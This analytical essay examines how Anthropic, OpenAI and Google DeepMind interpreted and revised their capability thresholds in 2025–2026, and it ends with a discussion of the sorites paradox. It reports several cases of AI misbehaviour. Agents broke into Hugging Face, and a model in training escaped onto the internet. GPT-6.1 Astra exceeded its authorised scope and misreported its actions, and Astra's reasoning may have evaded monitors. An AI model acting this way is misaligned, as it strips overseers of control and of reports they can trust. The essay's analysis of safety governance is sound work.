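
Anthropic also said it rewrote the policy because governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety, and because the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. The post cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

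The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding and grades itself on. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers Anthropic's models together and explains how their abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards relate. Outside experts must review the report under certain conditions, which Anthropic said its models did not yet meet.

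Most newspapers reported that Anthropic had ended its old promise to pause, though the word "pause" doesn't appear in the announcement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do that, but the old policy was valuable because it required Anthropic to pause under specified conditions.

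The rewrite also replaced the threshold for automating junior research. The new threshold is met if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1. This makes the threshold considerably higher, because twice as much work from researchers does not produce twice the progress if they are waiting for computers to finish their experiments. A model could replace every junior researcher at Anthropic and still fall short of the threshold, so the policy no longer depended on the question that Anthropic had put to its 16 employees.

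### Did the old rules discourage honest rulings?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, said one reason for it was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. If a declaration forces a company to meet requirements it can't, or to stop while its competitors carry on, everyone involved has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. When thresholds are vague and tests are saturated, they can usually reach that finding without saying anything false.

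The record before the rewrite fits this argument fairly well. Anthropic quickly applied safeguards for Opus 4, where they were manageable, and relied on a small survey where crossing a threshold would have brought more demanding duties. But it also wrote the sabotage report, which it is unlikely to have done if it had only wanted to avoid the work. Two cases can't show that incentives distorted either decision.

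The argument also shows only that a company should not be the sole judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold. One remedy is to make crossing less burdensome for the company, as Anthropic did, but another is to keep the burden and let someone else decide whether the company has crossed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made its specific commitments, considers that strategy a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks people had relied on them, and that breaking them made it harder for governments and other developers to trust any such promise in future. He argues that withdrawing a mistaken promise may be right but still hurts the company.

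In a second post, which assesses the policy as a new document, Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the text at any time, and its main standard is whether there is a good argument that a model is safe, so the policy's value depends on how far one trusts the company. He sees some value in the regular Risk Reports and in the requirement that top executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve large advances. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Mowshowitz also endorses a test proposed by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, under which Anthropic's experiment in self-government has largely failed if the company doesn't follow the rules it now recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is ahead.

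Mowshowitz is right that under the new text, outsiders can no longer accuse Anthropic, even in principle, of breaking a promise to pause. They can only say that its arguments are poor. But the old promise offered less protection than its wording suggested, because it had never been seriously tested and by February 2026 Anthropic itself doubted that it could recognise when the promise applied.

### What replaced the rulings

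The Risk Reports are meant to make up for some of this, since they argue about risk directly and don't depend on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5, then one of the company's strongest models, and another that it calls only "Model 2". Much of the report concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model has harmful aims of its own. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

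Anthropic gives four arguments for the second of these. Earlier models give reason to think such misalignment is unlikely. The company's experience with training processes designed to produce bad models makes it "somewhat unlikely", as does the way it trained the models in question. Tests of the models themselves make it unlikely. Together, these moderate reasons can justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. They would fail together if a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, which the report lists among its limitations. The report also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would make earlier models a poor guide to the next one.

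According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR found the methodology of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports questionable but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it, especially when a model is weak enough that other arguments support the same conclusion. But Anthropic will have to use its method again on stronger models, for which those other arguments may no longer hold.

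### Mythos, Fable and the second weapons threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, while it was preparing and releasing much stronger models. The table lists these revisions alongside Anthropic's decisions about models since May 2025.

| Date | Policy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2: more insiders exempt from the security standard | |
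| 22 May 2025 | | Opus 4 released with ASL-3 safeguards |
| November 2025 | | Opus 4.5 ruled below the research threshold; promise of sabotage reports |
| 10 February 2026 | | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, also ruled below the threshold |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0: the rewrite | |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1: research threshold clarified | |
| 29 April 2026 | Version 3.2: more powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | |
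| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3: threshold for new weapons revised | |
| 9 June 2026 | | Mythos 5 ruled below the threshold for new weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4: research threshold clarified again | |
| 22 September 2026 | | Opus 5.5 released |
| 9 November 2026 | | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 released |
| 10 November 2026 | Research threshold declared met | |

Some revisions tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But from the rewrite to version 3.4, Anthropic published a new version about every five weeks, roughly as often as new models came out, so anyone checking whether a model complied has to find out which version applied at the time.

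Of Anthropic's acts of restraint in this period, holding back Mythos hurt the company most. At first, only selected partners could use the model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the delay lasted four months, from February to June, and thought it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepts that this and similar choices hurt the company, but believes that other considerations forced several of them.

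Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. In its system card of 9 June, the company wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier. It now depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists, so significant help is not enough. A weapons threshold that Anthropic introduced in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the programmes of moderately resourced states. Under that wording, it would have been hard to argue that a model that significantly helps well-resourced groups fell below the threshold.

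Anthropic said it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern", which is a respectable reason. The company fears that a model will give people new abilities, and a well-funded team that already employs good scientists may save some months by using a model without becoming able to do anything new. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic changed the wording with Mythos 5 in mind. But a company that rewords a threshold shortly before applying it could remove much of the suspicion by publishing its ruling under both wordings. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the result and, if it did, judge the reasons for it.

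Anthropic also continued to work on its safeguards. In February it set a goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that it achieved this on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. This helps in borderline cases, because better safeguards make it less important whether a model is just above or just below the threshold. But the goal was nonbinding, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it.

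### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Its amended prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 10 November a second amendment stated that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

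Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. He is right, because the threshold describes a rate of progress, which a tester can't measure by examining one model. A company can measure that rate only by comparing several models over months. By the time it is sure the rate has doubled, it has been working at double speed for a while, so it has to rely on a forecast if it wants to act in time.

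METR's researchers provided some outside evidence about the rate after Anthropic let them examine internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This resembles the threshold, but the threshold uses the years from 2018 to 2024 as its comparison and concerns capabilities as a whole, including messier work where AI may help less.

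The declaration lends some support to Karnofsky's explanation. In February, when crossing the threshold would have triggered firm duties, Anthropic ruled that its model was below it. In November, under looser rules, it declared a higher threshold met before any single model had clearly reached it. But the prospectus is another possible explanation. A company about to sell shares has good reason to disclose a risk early, because it can face legal claims if it misleads investors. The two explanations could both be true, and we can't tell from one declaration how much each contributed.

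It is also unclear how much the declaration changed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The prospectus mentioned possible updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 went on sale the day before the declaration.

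On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced more concrete steps. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches describes the measure more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect the model weights. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

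The declaration can't have directly prompted it either. As Tech Trenches points out, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already disclosed that it had decided to delay the training by more than a month. The company had therefore chosen to slow down at least two weeks before it ruled that it had met the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

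Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Two weeks is a short time to study a new model, given that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

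Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so nobody outside can verify the delay. It still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is fair for the public, but outside evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic, with access similar to that of employees, might be able to confirm the dates. Anthropic alone will still decide when training resumes. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

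## How did OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide?

Anthropic reworded its thresholds several times while it was applying them. OpenAI, by contrast, judged its models by one text from April 2025 until at least September 2026, which makes it easier to see how a company handles vague wording that stays the same. In shortened form, OpenAI defines its levels as follows:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
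| Biology and chemistry | Enables novices to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal |
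| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's obligations at High differ by area. In biology, the safeguards are mainly meant to prevent misuse. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before employees use it on a large scale. In self-improvement, it only has to tighten its security. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt development.

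OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model and sets in advance the scores that suggest it may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group can rule that it is below the threshold without further testing. Otherwise, the group can rule that the model has crossed the threshold, or order slower work such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Besides the scores, OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two conscientious groups could therefore interpret the same results differently, and an outsider could not show that either had broken the policy.

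### Which releases need a ruling?

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better at programming than GPT-4o, without a system card (a safety report). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. Critics replied that better performance made a safety report more necessary. OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 probably added little danger, but outsiders could not check this without a report.

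The framework that OpenAI published the next day covers any release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already dealt with. Its examples include frontier models and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. According to a footnote, a model adapted from one below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain.

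This spares the company from retesting every minor update. How safe it is depends on which earlier model OpenAI compares each update with. If it uses the last model it ruled on, small improvements add up and eventually count as significant. If it uses the latest release, ten updates in a row could each be too small to need a ruling but together take the model over the threshold. OpenAI doesn't say which it uses, and leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group.

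### Biology: safeguards without a finding

OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The warning appeared in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI repeated the warning in June and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and other software for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in the way the threshold describes.

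This was precautionary activation, as with Anthropic's Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI had been preparing since its first warning, so caution was easier by July than it would have been in February. However, a precaution is easily mistaken for a finding. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) said that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'", as if the tests had confirmed the warning.

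### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking in the second half of 2025. In capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into deliberately weakened systems to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. That was a sensible response to a fast series of releases, because safeguards take time to build and nobody could say which model would need them first.

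The announcement also described High differently, as the level at which a model could develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "well-defended systems" or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This standard is harder to meet than the framework's, which a model can meet by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, stealthy or not. The difference did no visible harm, because on 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High without waiting for proof that it had reached that level.

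The next step took six months. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had drawn this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert judgment. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

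By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. OpenAI accepted these substantial delays and computing demands before it had formally ruled on Astra.

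The ruling came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, and this time OpenAI had direct evidence. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was inconclusive because the model might have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new version of the test using 20 serious flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

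Testers can safely watch a model hack computer systems in a sealed environment, but they can't safely watch novices make a pathogen. This probably explains much of why OpenAI could conclude that a model had reached the capability threshold in cybersecurity, when in biology it had only been unable to rule that out.

The published evidence does not strictly meet the threshold, which requires working attacks of all severity levels in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system, and could have argued that two systems are not many. It chose the more cautious interpretation and deserves credit for that.

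By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the ruling had little practical effect. The same post declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release, so the duty to halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards didn't require it to stop anything. The delay had come earlier, when OpenAI admitted doubt. This sequence avoids the problem that Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old rules, since nobody has to stop work because of a single word. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same finding on 1 September if the safeguards had not been ready. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but two weeks before the ruling it said that update was still to come.

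### What OpenAI released

Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than a month after OpenAI first suspected that it was Critical. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

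The case for release depended on those safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse. It also built a test environment, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, where a model could attack the surrounding systems when its task was too hard. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

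OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is less reassuring about monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. Monitors could therefore be flagging Astra less because it behaves better or because its reasoning reveals less. Better behaviour is probably part of the explanation, because OpenAI says it found evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI's trap doesn't depend only on reading the model's reasoning.

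By contrast, an outside test by the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. OpenAI's trap and the institute's simulation tested responses to different temptations, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that Astra is "better aligned" in the situations OpenAI tested but may not be in others.

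### A model refused for its behaviour

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without asking permission or misreported its actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

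OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety. The trade-off is plausible because an agent that keeps looking for a way past an obstacle will sometimes find one it was not supposed to use.

The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as "near-Astra intelligence" for programming, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's price per token (developers pay by the token, a small unit of text). OpenAI was therefore willing to sell models of roughly Astra's ability, and had refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved.

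Capability still mattered indirectly, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it can break into hardened systems than if it can do little. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misbehaviour in Critical models. But crossing the threshold was not in itself a reason to refuse release, since GPT-6 Astra had crossed it and was on sale. So far, OpenAI has responded to models that cross a capability threshold with delays, safeguards and restricted functions. The one finished model it is known to have shelved on safety grounds in this period failed a test of something other than capability.

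A company may also find it easier to reject a model for its behaviour than for its dangerous abilities. Those abilities tend to grow with each model, so a company that rejected every model more able than the last would release almost nothing. Misbehaviour can fall from one model to the next, so a company can reasonably require a new model to behave no worse than its predecessor. Rejecting a model for misbehaviour also makes commercial sense, because customers dislike an agent that oversteps its instructions and lies about it, whereas few will complain that a model is too good at hacking. The shelving shows that OpenAI will hold back a model its customers would have had reason to distrust, but it is weaker evidence about what the company would do with a well-behaved model that would be dangerous if misused.

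The low price of GPT-6.1 Sol exposes another gap in OpenAI's thresholds. An attacker with a fixed budget can buy five times as many Sol tokens as Astra tokens. If the two models use similar numbers of tokens and succeed nearly as often per attempt, Sol may be more useful for large-scale attacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity does refer to scale, but its Critical threshold covers only what a model can do, not what it costs to do it often.

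### Decisions from October to December 2026

OpenAI had halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model in training found a way onto the internet on 20 September and used a public chatbot. Monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, although OpenAI had told its staff in August to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that such an alarm was false.

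The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome, so OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol during it. The company has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That helps if the September delay was technical, but not if staff took two hours to decide. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed requiring structured safety documentation for training runs.

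Releases soon resumed. GPT-6 reached ChatGPT users worldwide from 7 October, and GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model for computer use, followed on 26 October. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws and rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. This ability helps defenders or attackers depending on who has it, so selecting the users reduces the risk more than it would for a model whose main danger is accidents.

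On ExploitGym, another test of developing attacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, Astra 42.4 and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and the other two Critical. It did not base the ratings on this test alone, but they show roughly where it draws the line. If a model scored 37, neither the threshold's wording nor the earlier ratings would settle which rating it should get. A cheaper model just below Astra could easily score in that range.

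Outsiders have gained more access since then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements made in November that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The four groups will work on alignment, monitoring and the quality of OpenAI's own tests, but will not decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

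Around 1 December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models, a natural choice after the findings about Astra. The proposal would replace a vague word with a number, a score for text prediction. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company computes them with internal code.

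### Is the self-improvement threshold usable?

To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, a model must be "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or bring about "a generational model improvement" at five times the 2024 speed for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of such an improvement and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

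An online post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI doesn't say what a generation is, how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or how many months count as several. The releases of 2026 support this objection. If the two months from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra produced a new generation, OpenAI was progressing a little more than twice as fast as in 2024. The change of number from 5 to 6 and the scores on unfamiliar games suggest that they did. The scores on computer use suggest a much smaller step, so anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which test to use.

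The post's second objection is that the threshold comes too late. Six months at five times the normal speed would produce two and a half years of progress before the halt (the post's figure is roughly three). Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only a doubling. Reading "several" as three months would halve the figure to fifteen months, which is still a lot of progress before stopping. The objection is sound if the threshold is meant to give warning, because a developer that expects acceleration can't safely wait for several months of proof.

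With good enough data, a company could detect a fivefold acceleration, which the post suggests might be lost in measurement uncertainty. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training methods become more efficient, which runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. If a company had two independent estimates of that quality, one for 2024 and one for now, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of a little over two in either direction. A true fivefold acceleration would still stand out, though a twofold one would not. A few months of data would give a much poorer estimate than Epoch AI's. Choosing a threshold is still awkward, because a lower one would prompt earlier action but make it harder to tell when it had been crossed.

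The post proposes a halt when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months of full-time work, or about 340 hours. By the lowest of METR's three estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol was at a thirtieth of that limit, and by the highest, the model might already have passed it. With estimates this far apart, nobody can yet apply the limit, even though its wording would be precise.

The case for independent judgment is stronger, because undefined terms matter less when someone without a stake in the release decides what they mean. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 system card without outside evaluators. METR partly filled this gap when it assessed Sol in June.

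### Google DeepMind's early alarms

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels. A test result at this threshold indicates that a model might reach the critical level before the company next runs its tests. An alert is mainly a warning about the next few months, while OpenAI says it cannot rule out a level when it is unsure about the model it has just tested.

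Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert in 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 said that the model had not reached the first critical level for help with cyberattacks, at which a model would cut the cost of a major attack to a tenth or less. But it had passed the alert threshold, and Google thought that revised versions might reach the critical level in the following months. The company kept the model on sale while it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. That was reasonable if Google was right about how far the model was from the critical level, but outsiders had little way to check.

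Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it had not published one sooner because the release was "experimental". The first card was short, and critics complained that it lacked results from tests for dangerous abilities. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

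Google and OpenAI gave similar reasons for not reporting on models the public could already use. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier, but a model's risk doesn't depend on what the company calls it. Google's excuse was weaker, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models available and later passed an alert threshold.

Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at its introduction at the end of September 2026. It may have done so out of concern about dangerous abilities, but companies also limit access to new models when they are short of computing power or want to try them on a few customers first. Outsiders would need to see Google's ruling on the threshold, and the test results behind it, to know whether a threshold played any part.

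## Does the sorites paradox show that no line can be drawn?

Many of the models in these decisions were only a little stronger than their predecessors. The sorites paradox seems to show that no threshold could stop a series of such models. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

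### The argument in both directions

Imagine 21 models, each slightly more capable than the one before. All have the same safeguards, so only their abilities differ. Model 1 can barely write a paragraph, while model 21 could guide almost any amateur through making a biological weapon. Let S(n) mean "model n is safe to release". The argument then runs:

1. S(1).
2. For every n from 1 to 20, if S(n), then S(n + 1).
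3. Therefore, S(21).

The second line, the tolerance premise, is that one small step never changes whether the word "safe" applies. It seems true because the words in real thresholds are vague. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, defines a capability threshold as a level at which access to a model would "significantly enhance" someone's ability to cause severe harm. It is hard to believe that one small improvement could turn insignificant help into significant help.

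The argument works equally well backwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out for heaps. Model 21 is not safe, and if a model is not safe, then neither is the one just below it, which is hardly weaker. After twenty steps, we conclude that model 1 is too dangerous to release.

Both arguments use the same tolerance premise, since "if model 12 is safe, so is model 13" is logically equivalent to "if model 13 is not safe, neither is model 12". A company that uses the first argument to defend its latest release therefore cannot rebut a critic who uses the second to demand that it withdraw its first model. Because the premise is equally consistent with releasing every model and releasing none, a company cannot use it to decide where to stop.

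The sensible response is to reject the tolerance premise, which says that no small step ever matters, because we can be much surer that model 1 is safe and model 21 is not. But in ordinary logic, rejecting the premise means accepting that some model is safe while the next one is not. Philosophers disagree about how that can be true when nobody can say which model it is.

### A hidden line, or many possible lines

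Timothy Williamson and other "epistemicists" think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, model 12 might be the last safe one. The boundary depends on how people use the word "safe", but in such a complicated way that nobody could work out where it is.

Williamson adds that our knowledge of such matters needs a margin for error. We can know that a model is safe only if slightly stronger models are safe too. If model 12 is the last safe one, a developer that calls it safe is right only by luck, because it would probably have said the same of model 13. So a developer that wants to release only models it knows to be safe has to stop some way before the line, without knowing exactly where it is.

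Many philosophers find it hard to believe that vague words have hidden boundaries, and such boundaries are even less plausible for the wording of safety frameworks. People have used "bald" for centuries, but hardly anyone used Anthropic's phrase about substituting for "scarce human expertise" before the company wrote it, so it is hard to see what could have given the phrase an exact boundary. The advice about margins is still good, because tests are inaccurate even when a threshold's wording is exact.

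Kit Fine's theory, supervaluationism, doesn't require a hidden boundary. It holds that a vague word can be made precise in several ways, all consistent with its meaning. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose we could reasonably draw the line for "significant help" anywhere between multiplying an amateur's chance of success by 1.2 and multiplying it by 2. A model that multiplies it by 1.1 doesn't give significant help, and one that multiplies it by 3 does. For a model that multiplies it by 1.5, the statement "this model gives significant help" is neither true nor false.

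However we make the word "safe" precise, some model is the last safe one. So it is true that there is a last safe model, even though no particular model can truly be called the last safe one. Critics find it strange that a claim like this can be true when no instance of it is. But the theory makes good sense of a company's position in a borderline case. A company that knows all the facts and still can't classify a model has to make a decision, and it can choose any figure between 1.2 and 2 without misusing the word.

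A harder problem is why the range should start at exactly 1.2 and not at 1.19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, so a zone between true and false only moves the sharp line to the edge of the zone. Developers who apply safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold face the same difficulty, because it is also unclear how much doubt is enough. But a mistake at that edge is usually less serious, because a model there is probably still fairly harmless.

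### Twenty steps that are each 95 per cent true

In another group of theories, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a Polish philosopher, if A is true to degree *a* and B to degree *b*, then "if A, then B" is true to degree min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*). The statement is completely true unless B is less true than A, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them.

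Suppose that "model 1 is safe" is true to degree 1, "model 2 is safe" to degree 0.95, "model 3 is safe" to degree 0.90, and so on down to 0 for model 21. The first step, "if model 1 is safe, so is model 2", is then true to degree 1 − 1 + 0.95 = 0.95. The second is true to degree 1 − 0.95 + 0.90 = 0.95, and so are the rest. All twenty steps are nearly true, yet the conclusion that model 21 is safe is completely false, because each step lowers the degree of truth by 0.05 and twenty steps lower it from 1 to 0.

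The logic also suggests why the argument is so persuasive. Łukasiewicz's system has two ways of joining statements with "and". Under the first, the combined statement is as true as its least true part, so "all twenty steps hold" is true to degree 0.95. Under the second, the steps' shortfalls from full truth add up, so the same statement is true to degree 0. Someone who checks the steps one at a time is in effect using the first method and will find nothing wrong.

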